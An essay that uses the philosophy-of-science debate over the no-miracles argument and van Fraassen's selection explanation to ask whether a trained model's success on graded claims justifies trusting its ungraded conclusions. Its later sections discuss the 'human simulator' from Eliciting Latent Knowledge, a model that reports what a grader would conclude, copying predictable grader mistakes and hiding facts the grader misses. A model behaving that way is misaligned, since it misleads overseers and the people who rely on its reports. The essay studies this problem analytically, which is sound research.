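# Selection rather than truth as the explanation of a trained model's success on checked claims

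## From success on checked claims to trust in unchecked ones

A large language model is a program that produces text. It first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of writing. Developers then grade its outputs and adjust it to earn better grades. By the time they release it, it does well on most of what they know how to grade. One might infer from this record that a model that is right about nearly all the claims people can check is probably also right about the ones they can't.

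Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar inference. A scientific theory makes predictions that people can test, and it also describes things nobody can see, such as electrons. Realists take the success of the predictions as reason to believe the theory's account of electrons, while anti-realists do not. Bas van Fraassen, an anti-realist, offered a selection explanation: scientists threw out the theories that failed, so the success of the remaining ones can be explained without appeal to truth. One could similarly suggest that a trained model passes its checks because training removed whatever did not pass.

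A checked claim is one made by a model and scored by a grader, which may be a person, another model, a set of tests or a program that verifies proofs. An unchecked claim is one that no grader has scored or can score.

Suppose a pension fund gives a model the 600-page file on a toll road and asks whether the tolls will cover the debt. The model returns twelve pages containing forty quotations from the file, several tables of sums, and the conclusion that the tolls will cover the debt in all but the worst case. Programs can search the file for each quotation and redo the sums. It is much harder to grade whether the conclusion follows. A grader would have to read the whole file, notice what the model left out, and decide how far to trust a traffic forecast that came from the contractor. This would take days, which few graders have, and two graders who did the work might still disagree.

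People who grade such reports professionally are in roughly this position. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws 8,160 yes-or-no checkpoints from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports. A checkpoint might be whether a report on an oil producer compares it with named competitors. Two AI judges applied the checkpoints and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but each agreed less well with a human auditor (0.49 and 0.43). The checkpoints record only whether an analysis is present, so a report can satisfy them with bad facts or bad reasoning. The judges also looked for flaws in the arguments, but the team left those verdicts out of the score because the two judges agreed too little about them.

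### How developers train a model on grades

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the classic recipe for this method, known as RLHF, into three steps. Developers first take a model that can only continue a text and train it on questions paired with good answers until it can answer questions. Next they show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those choices. In the last step, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's internal numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used about 33,000 questions for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

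The reward model gives each answer a single number, *r*. The usual formula turns two such numbers into a prediction about a human judge:

probability that the judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

With equal scores the predicted chance is 50%, and a 2-point lead for A raises it to about 88%. Developers fit the scores so that the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no separate term for whether A is correct, so correctness affects the scores only as far as it influenced the people who chose. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often not correct. It was better than the alternative shown, but both may have been wrong. He calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

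For some tasks, developers don't need the reward model. If the question is the sum of the primes below 20, a short program extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. If the task is to write code, a program runs the code on inputs whose correct outputs are already known. The reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Developers sample several answers to each question, adjust the model to make the rewarded answers more likely, and repeat the process, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same questions. A test on the final answer gives the same reward for 77 however the model arrived at it.

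The two kinds of grade have different weaknesses. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the learned reward model as an approximation whose flaws the model being trained can find, whereas a program returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute to run. But a program can only grade tasks whose results can be checked by computation, which mostly excludes open-ended helpfulness. Rubrics fall between the two. Developers attach a list of criteria to a question, and an AI judge applies them.

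For the document model, developers would probably use all of these: string search for the quotations, recalculation for the sums, and a rubric or a reward model for the rest. The rest is harder to check. According to *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), writing long reports "rarely admits a single reliable verifier". In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), part of the reward concerns citations. A judge model rates how well the source supports each cited claim, and decides whether each uncited claim needed a citation. An unsupported factual statement loses marks, but a transition, a summary or a reasoning step gets full marks on this component. A sentence beginning "therefore" can get those marks even if its conclusion doesn't follow, though other parts of the reward may penalise the bad inference.

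### Passing and being right

An output passes when the grader accepts it, and it is right when it is factually correct. Training on grades responds to whether an output passes, so being right affects training only by affecting whether the output passes.

A check can reject a correct answer or accept a misleading one. The document model may compute a debt ratio correctly but fail because it wrote the figure in a format that the checking program does not recognise. It may also pass the string search by quoting a contractor's forecast word for word while leaving out the next sentence, in which the contractor withdraws the forecast.

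*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured a gap of this kind. The researchers had 14 models write cited reports, then checked whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts attributed to it. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but support for the facts ranged from 39% to 77%. The researchers then let two of the models search for longer. As the limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2 tool calls to 150, its factual support fell from 79% to 17%. Its scores for links and topics stayed above 92%, so a grader that tested only those would have missed the decline.

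Newer models have since replaced these, and the percentages will have changed. They still show that "passes nearly every check" is a generous description of a real system, and that its accuracy depends on which checks are meant. The factual check was also a grader, an AI judge that the researchers calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. People usually discover that a lenient grader was wrong by using a stricter one. No stricter grader is available for an unchecked claim, which is why the inference from the rest of the record matters so much there.

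### The no-miracles argument

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart gave an early version of the realist's case, which *Realism, Miracles, and the Common Cause* (1982) quotes. If talk of electrons is only a device for predicting what happens in galvanometers and cloud chambers, which register currents and particle tracks, then Smart says "we must believe in a cosmic coincidence", since the instruments behave just as they would if there were electrons. Hilary Putnam gave the argument its name in 1975, when he wrote that every philosophy except realism makes the success of science a miracle. In this debate, the line between the observable and the unobservable depends on human perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* defines the observable as what people can perceive with their unaided senses under favourable conditions, which includes planets but not protons.

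Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, treats the miracle argument as an inference to the best explanation and spells out its premises, which for a theory T are roughly as follows.

1. If one explanation of a fact is the best available, it is reasonable to believe that explanation.
2. T's predictions about observable things come out true.
3. The truth of T, including what it says about unobservable things, would explain this.
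4. No available rival explains it as well.
5. So it is reasonable to believe that T is true.

Musgrave concludes only that it is reasonable to believe T tentatively, not that T is true or even probably true. A reasonable belief can still turn out false. Many realists also claim only that theories are approximately true, since even the best ones are likely to be wrong somewhere.

For the document model, checked claims take the place of observable predictions and unchecked claims the place of unobservable things.

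1. If one explanation of a fact is the best available, it is reasonable to believe that explanation.
2. The model passes nearly every check on its quotations and sums.
3. An accurate grasp of the documents, which also shapes its conclusions, would explain this.
4. No available rival explains it as well.
5. So it is reasonable to believe the model's conclusions, although nobody has checked them.

The analogy is close but imperfect. We can never see an electron with the naked eye, but a conclusion may go unchecked only because checking it costs too much, and a larger budget or a better tool could change that. This difference helps anyone who wants to trust the model, because some unchecked claims can be checked later.

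In physics, a theory's statements about electrons help to entail the instrument readings, so a correct prediction bears on the statements in doubt. The argument for the model is also weaker here, because the model's conclusion about the toll road entails none of its forty quotations. If anything connects them, it is that one underlying competence produced both, which the argument's third premise assumes. Musgrave's treatment of partial success shows how that assumption might fail. He observes that "All swans are white" served European bird-watchers well because a narrower claim is true, that all European swans are white. Likewise, reliable copying and correct addition would explain a model's excellent record on quotations and sums, whether or not it had good judgement about traffic forecasts.

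### Bayes's rule in odds form

How far a record of passing should move someone is a question about probabilities, and odds are the easiest way to handle it. If a hypothesis has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. To go back from odds of *q*, divide *q* by 1 + *q*. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, state the rule for taking account of new evidence:

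posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that the hypothesis is true before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The evidence supports the hypothesis if the factor is above 1, counts against it if the factor is below 1, and does neither if the factor is exactly 1.

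If the pension fund starts with a 20% probability that the document model's conclusions are generally sound, how much that should rise after the model passes a long audit of its quotations and sums depends on how often a model with unsound conclusions would also pass. If a model with sound conclusions would pass 90% of the time and one with unsound conclusions 10% of the time, the Bayes factor is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds rise from 1 to 4 to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%. But a model with unsound conclusions might pass 75% of the time if its developers had trained it on quotations and sums until it rarely got them wrong. The Bayes factor would then be 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, and the probability would rise only to about 23%. The fund would learn almost nothing about the conclusions from the same audit result.

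The starting probability also matters. With prior odds of 1 to 99, even the factor of 9 raises the probability only to about 8%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics use this point against the original argument, because nobody knows what share of theories are approximately true to begin with, and without that share even a theory's striking success can't show how probable its truth is. The philosopher John Worrall replies that the objection depends on a misleading translation of the argument into probabilities. It is somewhat easier to make progress on this dispute for models, because a developer can pay experts to read a sample of reports in full and roughly estimate how often such models reason well.

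Smart's "cosmic coincidence" amounts to a claim that the denominator of the Bayes factor is tiny, meaning that a theory wrong about electrons would hardly ever predict the instrument readings correctly. For a trained model, the size of the denominator depends on whether the model passes checks because it is right or because training removed whatever failed them.

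## Van Fraassen's reply and the objection that it does not say why the survivors succeed

Van Fraassen's selection explanation takes up two short paragraphs of his book *The Scientific Image* (1980). He offers it as an answer to realists, who want science, in his words, "to explain its own success". Park, in *On the Evolutionary Defense of Scientific Antirealism* (2014), takes him to agree with Putnam that the steady success of scientific predictions needs explaining, but van Fraassen rejects truth as the explanation.

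Van Fraassen's example is a mouse that runs from a cat. Saint Augustine held that the mouse runs because it perceives that the cat is its enemy, which explains the running by a match between the mouse's idea and a fact about cats. A Darwinist can explain it without mentioning the mouse's ideas. "Species which did not cope with their natural enemies no longer exist," van Fraassen writes, so we observe only those that cope. He then applies this to theories. Every theory faces fierce competition, and the survivors are "the ones which in fact latched on to actual regularities in nature". Realists resemble Augustine because they explain a theory's success by a match between the theory and hidden parts of the world.

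Van Fraassen's comparison of theories to mice is loose, because a cat eats mice whereas a theory usually loses to another theory, and he moves from one mouse to whole species without comment. But his argument needs only a test that removes some candidates and leaves others. For the model that reads the toll-road file, Augustine's kind of explanation would be that it quotes accurately because it understands the file. A Darwinian explanation would be that its developers altered or abandoned models that misquoted, so customers rarely encounter one that misquotes much.

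### Success without truth about unobservable things

Van Fraassen can allow that the surviving theories have latched on to something real because he separates truth from a weaker property, empirical adequacy. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. His position, constructive empiricism, is that science aims at empirical adequacy, and that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, the definition covers all actual observable events, including those nobody will ever witness. Believing that a theory is empirically adequate therefore already goes well beyond the evidence, though not as far as believing that it is true.

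Later in the book, van Fraassen makes the definition more exact. He treats a theory as a family of mathematical structures, each representing a way the world could be if the theory held. Some parts of each structure stand for what people can observe and measure, and the rest for what they can't. The theory is empirically adequate if the observable parts of at least one structure match the actual phenomena one for one. The rest of that structure need not correspond to anything.

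Ancient astronomy has a good approximate example. Mars occasionally seems to stop, move backward against the stars, and then go forward again. In Copernicus's system this happens when the Earth, on its yearly orbit, overtakes Mars. In Ptolemy's system the Earth stands still, and Mars travels on a small circle whose centre travels around a larger one. Musgrave points out that Ptolemy gave the small circles of the outer planets a period of one year. The Earth's yearly motion is therefore present in Ptolemy's system, but as a motion of the planets. Ptolemy could predict the reversals because he had captured a real regularity, even though he was wrong about what was moving.

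A false theory can therefore predict better than its rivals and remain accepted for centuries. Van Fraassen gives more recent examples. Newton's theory of gravitation explained the tides, and Bohr's theory of the atom explained the spectrum of hydrogen, but physicists no longer think either is true. Scientists who choose between theories by comparing them with observations will keep an empirically adequate false theory as readily as a true one.

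A theory can pass every test so far without being empirically adequate. Park (2022), in *The Realist and Selectionist Explanations for the Success of Science*, calls a theory successful if some of what it implies about phenomena is true, and empirically adequate if all of it is. The philosopher Gideon Rosen compared the hypothesis that a theory fits all observable phenomena with the hypothesis that it fits all those observed so far, and noted that the evidence now in hand favours neither over the other. Selection guarantees only that the surviving theories fit what people have already checked. Van Fraassen credits them with more than that when he writes that they latched on to actual regularities. Likewise, when a developer discards every model that has misquoted, the remaining models may still misquote later.

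### The charge of explaining survival by survival

Realists objected that this explains very little. Musgrave complained in 1988 that nobody explains why an animal thrives by saying that it would have died out otherwise. Philip Kitcher, another realist, wrote in 1993 that van Fraassen had come close to the caricature of Darwinism in which the fittest survive and the fittest are whichever survive. Park adds that the kinetic theory of heat first made true predictions and then stayed in use because of them, so its staying in use can't be what made them true.

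The strength of this objection depends on the question selection is meant to answer. If someone asks why mice have survived, it explains little to say that the animals that failed to survive are gone. But if someone asks why all the mice around here run from cats, it is informative to say that there used to be mice that didn't run and the cats ate them. Running from cats is a trait, and survival is one of its results. In a theory, the corresponding trait is accurate prediction. Selection explains why that trait is so common among the theories in current textbooks, which is informative to someone who didn't know that scientists discard failed theories.

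Kitcher also complained that van Fraassen stopped at "a relatively shallow level of Darwinian explanation". A biologist who knows that cats ate the slow mice goes on to ask which traits of the surviving mice, and which features of their habitats, let them escape. Kitcher thought that philosophers should likewise ask which features of successful theories make them succeed.

Jarrett Leplin made this complaint in 1997 without any biology, in a passage that Boyce quotes in *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* (2018). If we ask why the Wimbledon finalists are such great tennis players, it is reasonable to answer that the tournament is very hard to get into and that weaker players don't last. But this doesn't explain why these two people in particular are great players. One may have a fast serve and the other unusual stamina. Leplin writes that "it is their being great that explains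 their having managed to survive". Peter Lipton had used a simpler case in 1991, a club that admits only people with red hair. The rule explains why everyone in the room has red hair, but not why any one member does, since that person would have had red hair without joining.

### Whether all the survivors share a reason for succeeding

Stathis Psillos, a realist, took Lipton's example further in 1999. Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, the genes it carries, from its phenotype, the traits it ends up with. According to Psillos, van Fraassen had given an explanation in terms of phenotype, because he said only that scientists keep theories that succeed empirically. Psillos thought the realist could accept this and add a deeper explanation in terms of genotype. On that explanation, all the successful theories share an underlying feature, approximate truth, which produces their success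 as certain genes produce red hair.

Biology supports Psillos's picture less than he supposed. Some people with red hair lack the genotype usually associated with it, and some who carry that genotype have hair of another colour. Genes also produce traits only in combination with an environment, and the environment helps to explain why those genes became common. Roughly speaking, the genes behind red hair also produce fair skin, which makes vitamin D efficiently under weak sunlight but is prone to cancer under strong sunlight, so they spread where the light was weak. Eyes fit the picture even less well. They evolved several times independently, through different sets of genes, because many kinds of animal could use light. If theories are like that, they may succeed for different reasons, and some may succeed without being even approximately true, as anti-realists such as Larry Laudan had argued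 since 1981.

Leplin and Lipton need to claim only that each survivor has some property that enabled it to pass, which is hard to deny. Psillos must also claim that this property is the same in every case and that it is approximate truth. A comparison with genes supports neither additional claim.

Suppose the pension fund tries thirty models on old files and keeps the three that never misquote. One might run a text search and paste in what it finds. Another might reproduce passages from its own reading of the file, and the third might quote only short sentences, which are hard to get wrong. The fund's rule explains why no model on the shortlist misquotes. But the three models use different methods, and the differences will matter when a file arrives as a bad scan and the text search finds nothing.

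Van Fraassen had already discussed the success of particular theories, about fifteen pages before the mouse example. Boyce reports that he thought it enough to explain a theory's success by the fact that certain observable regularities hold. For example, Ptolemy's predictions came true because Mars does reverse direction in the sky when Ptolemy said it would. If someone asks why that regularity holds, van Fraassen replies that even a realist must leave some regularities unexplained.

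Musgrave finds this circular. He writes that explaining why a theory is empirically adequate by its empirical adequacy amounts to inferring a statement from itself. The charge is fair if we want to explain why all the theory's observable predictions are true, but less fair if we want to explain only its record so far. A theory that is right about everything observable will have been right about the few hundred things that people tested. That is an explanation, though not a very satisfying one. Musgrave himself gives a better and more specific one for Ptolemy, whose theory succeeded because its account of the relative motions of the Earth, the sun and the outer planets was true, although the theory as a whole was false.

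### Relative success and continued success

K. Brad Wray has defended the selection explanation since 2007. One of his replies is that there is less success to explain than realists suppose. A theory survives by doing better than its competitors, by whatever measure scientists are using at the time, and it doesn't have to be very accurate to do that. Wray says, in passages quoted in van der Merwe's *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science* (2023), that "scientists set their own standards of success" and can relax them so that at least one theory meets them. These standards have changed over time. According to the historian Peter Dear, medieval astronomers generally wanted only to place a planet in the right sign of the zodiac, which allowed an error of up to fifteen degrees.

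When the standard for success is low, this removes some of the mystery. The best of thirty models may still misquote one passage in five, and its first place would not be much of a miracle. But some successes are impressive whoever the rivals are. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse to the minute, the weakness of other astronomers can't explain it. Van der Merwe objects that standards set by the community alone would come and go like fashions in art, and argues that the physical world constrains them.

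Lipton and Psillos also asked why past success should continue. Engineers build bridges expecting a theory that has predicted well to go on predicting well. Their confidence makes sense if the theory is approximately true, but it is less clear what they are entitled to expect if they know only that scientists have thrown out the theories that failed.

In his 2018 book, Wray answers with another comparison from biology. Nobody is surprised when a species that has survived until now survives a little longer. We would be surprised if it disappeared, unless its environment had changed or new competitors had arrived. This is reasonable over a few decades but closer to false over the periods in which natural selection mostly occurs, since about 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct. Wray's exceptions also cover the cases that interest realists most, because a new kind of experiment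 is a new environment for a theory, one that played no part in its selection. James Robert Brown pointed out in 1985 that most species could not survive a radical change in their environment, whereas scientists' theories get new predictions right more often than they would by chance.

Boyce discusses two answers that don't rely on species. One is Laudan's, which explains the success by the tests. If scientists test a theory severely and in many ways, its past successes are a good sample, and it is reasonable to expect more. The other answer is that testing favours empirically adequate theories, because inadequate ones tend to fail early. Boyce compares this to a club that admits only the rich. It will contain an unusual number of lottery winners, although being rich doesn't explain why anyone won the lottery. In the same way, a bias toward empirical adequacy could explain why scientists'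 theories so often go on succeeding, even if empirical adequacy is a poor explanation of why any one of them does.

Both answers require the anti-realist to trust some inferences from past cases to future ones. Shech (2022), in *Darwinian-Selectionist Explanation, Radical Theory Change, and the Observable-Unobservable Dichotomy*, argues that Wray needs to take a stance on inductive inference to defend his position. But the inferences needed here are modest. They run from observable things that scientists have tested to similar observable things, and they do not extend to electrons, which is consistent with van Fraassen's position. For the document model, they would justify some trust in its next forty quotations from a similar file, but not in what it concludes about the debt.

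### Whether selection and truth are rival explanations

Wray thinks that the selectionist and realist explanations are incompatible, and that the selectionist one is better. Erfanifar, in *A new perspective on No Miracle Argument*, lists Wray's reasons. Selection explains the success of every successful theory, and does so with a single mechanism, while truth explains only the success of the true ones. And when scientists replace a theory, a realist has to withdraw both the explanation of its success and the belief in whatever it described, while a selectionist has nothing to withdraw. Erfanifar remarks that these reasons show at most that selection is the better explanation, not that it is incompatible with the realist's.

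Wray also holds that realists can't explain why successful theories fail, since Ptolemy's theory, for example, did not stop being true in the seventeenth century. Park replies that scientists abandoned it for a theory closer to the truth. If a hundred people in Los Angeles each take a step toward the White House, none of them will arrive, but all of them will be closer. The comparison shows that a long series of false theories is consistent with steady progress, but not that there has been progress. We know where the White House is and can check which way people are walking, whereas in the disputed cases the realist has to infer from the theories' success that they are getting closer to the truth.

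Kok Yong Lee argued in 2021 that selection and truth give complementary explanations of why our theories succeed. He took the idea from the study of animal behaviour, where biologists separate questions about how a trait works from questions about how it evolved. A biologist who is asked why elephants have long noses may describe the genes that produce them or the history in which elephants with shorter noses died out. Both answers are correct, and a full understanding needs both. In Lee's view, selection explains how we came to have successful theories, and truth explains how those theories succeed.

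Park (2022) thinks that Lee begs the question against Wray by calling their explanations complementary. Calling two explanations complementary means accepting both. We don't say, for example, that the anger of Zeus and colliding masses of warm and cold air explain different aspects of lightning, because we no longer believe the explanation about Zeus. Wray likewise doesn't accept that theories succeed because they are true.

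Park is right about the word, but Lee's distinction doesn't depend on it. We could know the full history of elephants' noses without knowing which genes produce them. What produces the noses would still be a good question, even if someone had proposed the wrong genes. Likewise, an anti-realist who rejects truth as the mechanism still has to propose another or give a reason for not doing so. Park agrees that the explanations are compatible, which is already awkward for Wray, who presented selection as an alternative to truth.

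In both papers Park also asks whether an anti-realist is entitled to use Darwin's theory. Wray argues that scientists will probably replace today's theories, as they replaced earlier ones, and those include Darwin's. This is a problem for anyone who relies heavily on biology. It does little harm to the selection explanation itself, which depends only on the fact that scientists drop theories that predict badly. People could know that without knowing about evolution.

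### Whether a survivor's success could be a coincidence

Boyce defends selection even on the assumption that anti-realists can't explain why any particular theory succeeds. On Boyce's view, they only need to explain why scientists are so good at ending up with successful theories, and each theory's success "might as well be an extraordinary coincidence".

In Boyce's example, a customer of a firm called Psychics-R-Us picks 137 at random from the numbers 000 to 999. Someone named Clara sends a message correctly naming the number. The customer is impressed, but then learns that 100,000 people sent in guesses and that a computer chose Clara's at random from the correct ones. About 100 guesses would have been right by luck alone. The customer asks for a refund. The firm admits that somebody was bound to guess correctly but says the customer still hasn't explained how Clara did it, and the customer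 replies that she was lucky.

Suppose each of the 100,000 people has a one in a million chance of being a real psychic, and that a real psychic always gets the number right, while anyone else gets it right one time in 1,000. Clara's correct guess is then evidence of being psychic, with a Bayes factor of 1,000, and it raises the probability from one in a million to about one in 1,000. But a customer who knew the procedure could have worked out that figure before any message came. Among the correct guessers we expect 0.1 psychics and about 100 lucky people, so whoever the computer picks has about a one in 1,000 chance of being psychic. A correct message was practically certain to arrive from someone, so its arrival gives that customer no further reason to think the person chosen is psychic.

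Boyce applies this to theories. Learning that a particular theory survived raises the probability that it is true, but not the probability that whichever theory survives will be true. Boyce takes the realist and the anti-realist to disagree about the second probability. If most of the candidates that could pass are false, and the selection doesn't favour the true ones among them, the survivor is probably false.

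A realist can object that scientists often have only one or two serious candidates, not a pool of 100,000. Boyce answers on the selectionist's behalf that the number is small partly because scientists also want theories to be simple and to fit with what they already accept. If those preferences are no guide to truth, there may be many other theories that would have predicted just as well. Van Fraassen regards simplicity as a practical convenience and thinks it absurd to suppose that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated. He has also warned that scientists may be choosing the best of a bad lot. Boyce doesn't try to settle this dispute. He argues only that if selection explains why scientists are so good at finding successful theories, nobody needs a further explanation for each theory's success.

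The example also depends on how easy the test is. If the firm had asked for a second three-digit number, we would expect only 0.1 people in the pool to get both right by luck. That equals the expected number of psychics, so a Clara who passed both rounds would be about as likely to be psychic as lucky. After a third round, luck would be a very poor explanation. Boyce acknowledges that scientific theories, unlike Clara, are right again and again, and pure coincidence becomes harder to believe as that record grows.

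But truth is not the only alternative to luck. Ptolemy predicted the planets successfully hundreds of times because he had a reliable method, which did not require him to be right about what moved. An anti-realist can better explain a long record by looking for something like this than by appealing to coincidence.

### Which features a test can reach

The French philosopher Émile Chartier suggested a better comparison than the mouse in 1908. Boatbuilders copy existing boats. A badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two and nobody copies it, so one could say that the sea designs the boats by destroying those that don't work. The sea strictly limits the shape of a hull but has very little effect on the carvings. A century later, the biologists Deborah Rogers and Paul Ehrlich compared canoe designs across Polynesia and found that the features that affect how a canoe performs had changed more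 slowly than the decorative ones.

An islander who sees that a canoe design has lasted for generations can therefore infer that the hull is sound. The islander cannot infer whether the figures on the prow are good likenesses of the ancestors, because a poor likeness would not sink a canoe. Selection explains why the harbour contains only boats that float, but a boatbuilder can still examine any one of them to find out what keeps it afloat.

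The pension fund is in the same position with its three models. It knows why none of them misquotes, since it dropped the twenty-seven that did. But it has to find out how each one passed before it can decide what else to trust them with.

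## What training selects for: being right or satisfying the grader

The pension fund's three shortlisted models may use different methods to quote a file, but any method that works produces text that matches it. Methods for reaching conclusions can differ more. Suppose an analyst at the fund accepts or rejects each conclusion about a toll road's debt, and a developer trains a model until the analyst accepts nearly everything. The model may have become good at judging toll roads, or at predicting what the analyst would conclude and writing that.

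### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober illustrated a useful distinction with his young son's toy in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), in a passage quoted by the blog Hodges' Model (2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of plastic discs, with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and shaking the cylinder sends the smallest to the bottom. The smallest balls all happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. A small red ball would also have reached the bottom, and a large green one would have stuck near the top.

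Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, says there is selection *of* a trait if individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, and selection *for* a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. The toy therefore produces selection of green balls and selection for small size.

Sober was replying to Jerry Fodor, who had argued that claims about selection for a trait could be true only if there were a conscious chooser or general laws about which traits are fitter, and that nature has neither. But Fodor conceded that a version of the toy in which all the round marbles are red and all the holes are round selects for roundness, since its mechanism can't let anything else through. Sober thinks mechanisms in nature also determine which trait is selected for. If he is right, we can find out what a process selects for by examining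 how it works, even when two traits always occur together in what comes out.

A string search compares characters, so training on its verdicts selects for quotations that match the file. The analyst's grade depends on what the analyst concludes. Suppose the analyst was right about every file used in training. Then every conclusion that passed was both correct and acceptable to the analyst, just as every ball at the bottom was both green and small. But the analyst would have failed a correct conclusion they disbelieved and passed a wrong one they believed.

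If the analyst accepted a conclusion after redoing the work properly, its correctness helped cause the acceptance, so there was some selection for being right, in Sober's sense. There was no such selection on questions where the analyst can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

A ball in the toy falls because it is small, and there is little more to explain. But a model passes by producing conclusions the analyst accepts, and we can still ask how it does that, as Leplin did about his tennis finalists.

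### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes two ways a model could do this. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks good. Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some way represent the swap or the tampering. The developers add a component called the reporter to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

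Training might produce a direct translator, a reporter that looks up where the system represents the diamond as being and puts this into human terms. It might instead produce a human simulator, a reporter that works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and gives that as its answer.

Suppose the document model represents the fact that the contractor withdrew its traffic forecast on page 412, and that without the forecast the tolls won't cover the debt. A direct translator would report this. A human simulator would predict that an analyst with one afternoon won't reach page 412, and would answer that the tolls will cover the debt. It could do this without any intent to mislead, because it computes its answers by simulating the analyst.

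The direct translator is honest but not always right, because it repeats any mistakes the model has made about the file. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest answer as the one most probable given the model's beliefs, and a truthful answer as the one that is true. They prove that the two are the same for a model that is capable enough and has enough information.

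### Why the analyst's grades cannot favour the translator

Let *t* be the answer that the model's own understanding of a file supports, and *h* the answer the analyst reaches. The grade is 1 if the model's answer equals *h* and 0 otherwise.

1. A perfect simulator always answers *h*, so it scores 1 on every file.
2. The translator always answers *t*, so it scores 1 when *t* = *h* and 0 when they differ.
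3. If *t* = *h* on every training file, both have perfect scores.
4. If *t* and *h* differ on some training files, the simulator scores higher, even where the analyst is wrong.
5. So there is no file on which the translator scores higher than the simulator.

Suppose training uses 1,000 files and the analyst overlooks a withdrawn forecast in ten of them. The simulator scores 1,000 and a well-informed translator scores 990, so the training favours copying the analyst's oversight. If the developers find and remove those ten files, both score 990. A perfect record is then equally probable on either hypothesis, so the Bayes factor is 1. Someone who began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the translator should still have the same odds after 990 successes.

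The two reporters give different answers only where *t* and *h* differ. When the model has understood the file, those are the cases the analyst would have gotten wrong and the cases where the fund most needs the model.

The fourth step assumes that the simulator can predict the analyst's errors. No model can learn when the analyst will tick the wrong box by accident, so Friedl and colleagues limit their first theorem to learnable mistakes. If the grader makes such mistakes in training, any model that scores as well as possible under all conditions is a simulator of the grader. Real models don't score as well as possible, so one might be honest about most things and copy the analyst only on a few points. The second theorem concerns a grader that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any of the models that do equally well, it may produce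 the simulator. Honesty therefore isn't guaranteed, but the theorem doesn't establish how likely either result is.

A different grader can separate the two reporters. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool a second person who is watching, with the operator supplying the correct answers. A colleague at the fund could do the same by hiding a withdrawn forecast deep in a file and then grading the model's conclusion. A model that simulates a hurried analyst would fail this test, but one that simulates a very patient analyst, who looks for every trick a colleague might think of, would pass. It would differ from the translator only on problems that even the patient analyst would miss. Better graders reduce the number of claims on which the two reporters disagree, but passing their checks doesn't show that the reporters agree on every claim.

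### Whether this is only the ordinary problem of induction

One could object that every inductive inference has this problem. Any finite record fits countless rules, and people reasonably ignore most of them. Christiano and colleagues themselves set aside a reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect realistic training methods to rule it out. By the same reasoning, the objection goes, we needn't worry about the human simulator either.

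One reason is that nothing in training rewards the banana rule's exception, whereas the simulator follows the procedure that produced the grades. Christiano and colleagues remark that when people supply the labels, the human simulator is in a sense the correct way to produce them. Unlike the banana rule, the simulator also gains whenever the grader makes a predictable mistake.

In physics, by contrast, a galvanometer's reading doesn't depend on what the physicist believes about electrons. The theory that instruments show whatever physicists expect is plainly false, so nobody has to rule it out, but the corresponding theory about the analyst's grades is true.

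Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and never makes a mistake in training. They call it "underdetermined" whether a model trained on these labels will learn to predict correctness or the engineer's label. The two differ on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find. This problem is much narrower than induction in general, because they name one rival to predicting correctness and say where it would fail.

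The reply makes the simulator a serious candidate, but it doesn't show that any actual model is a simulator. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a related choice in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They showed language models a list of obviously true and obviously false claims, labelled as such, including the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The labels fitted both "is true" and "sounds true". They then asked about surprising claims, such as the true one that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During their initial training on text, the models switched back and forth between the two readings.

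These switches could be abrupt. In a similar test, the example sums had the answers 1, 2 and 3, and a model could either do the next sum or continue the count. One model with 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) went from 81% correct to 0% and back to 82% while its training data grew by about 2%. Larger models did better overall, but they switched in the same way on harder tasks. These models had not yet been trained on grades, so the results don't show which reporter such training would produce. They do suggest that we can't assume a model will settle on the reading "is true" by default.

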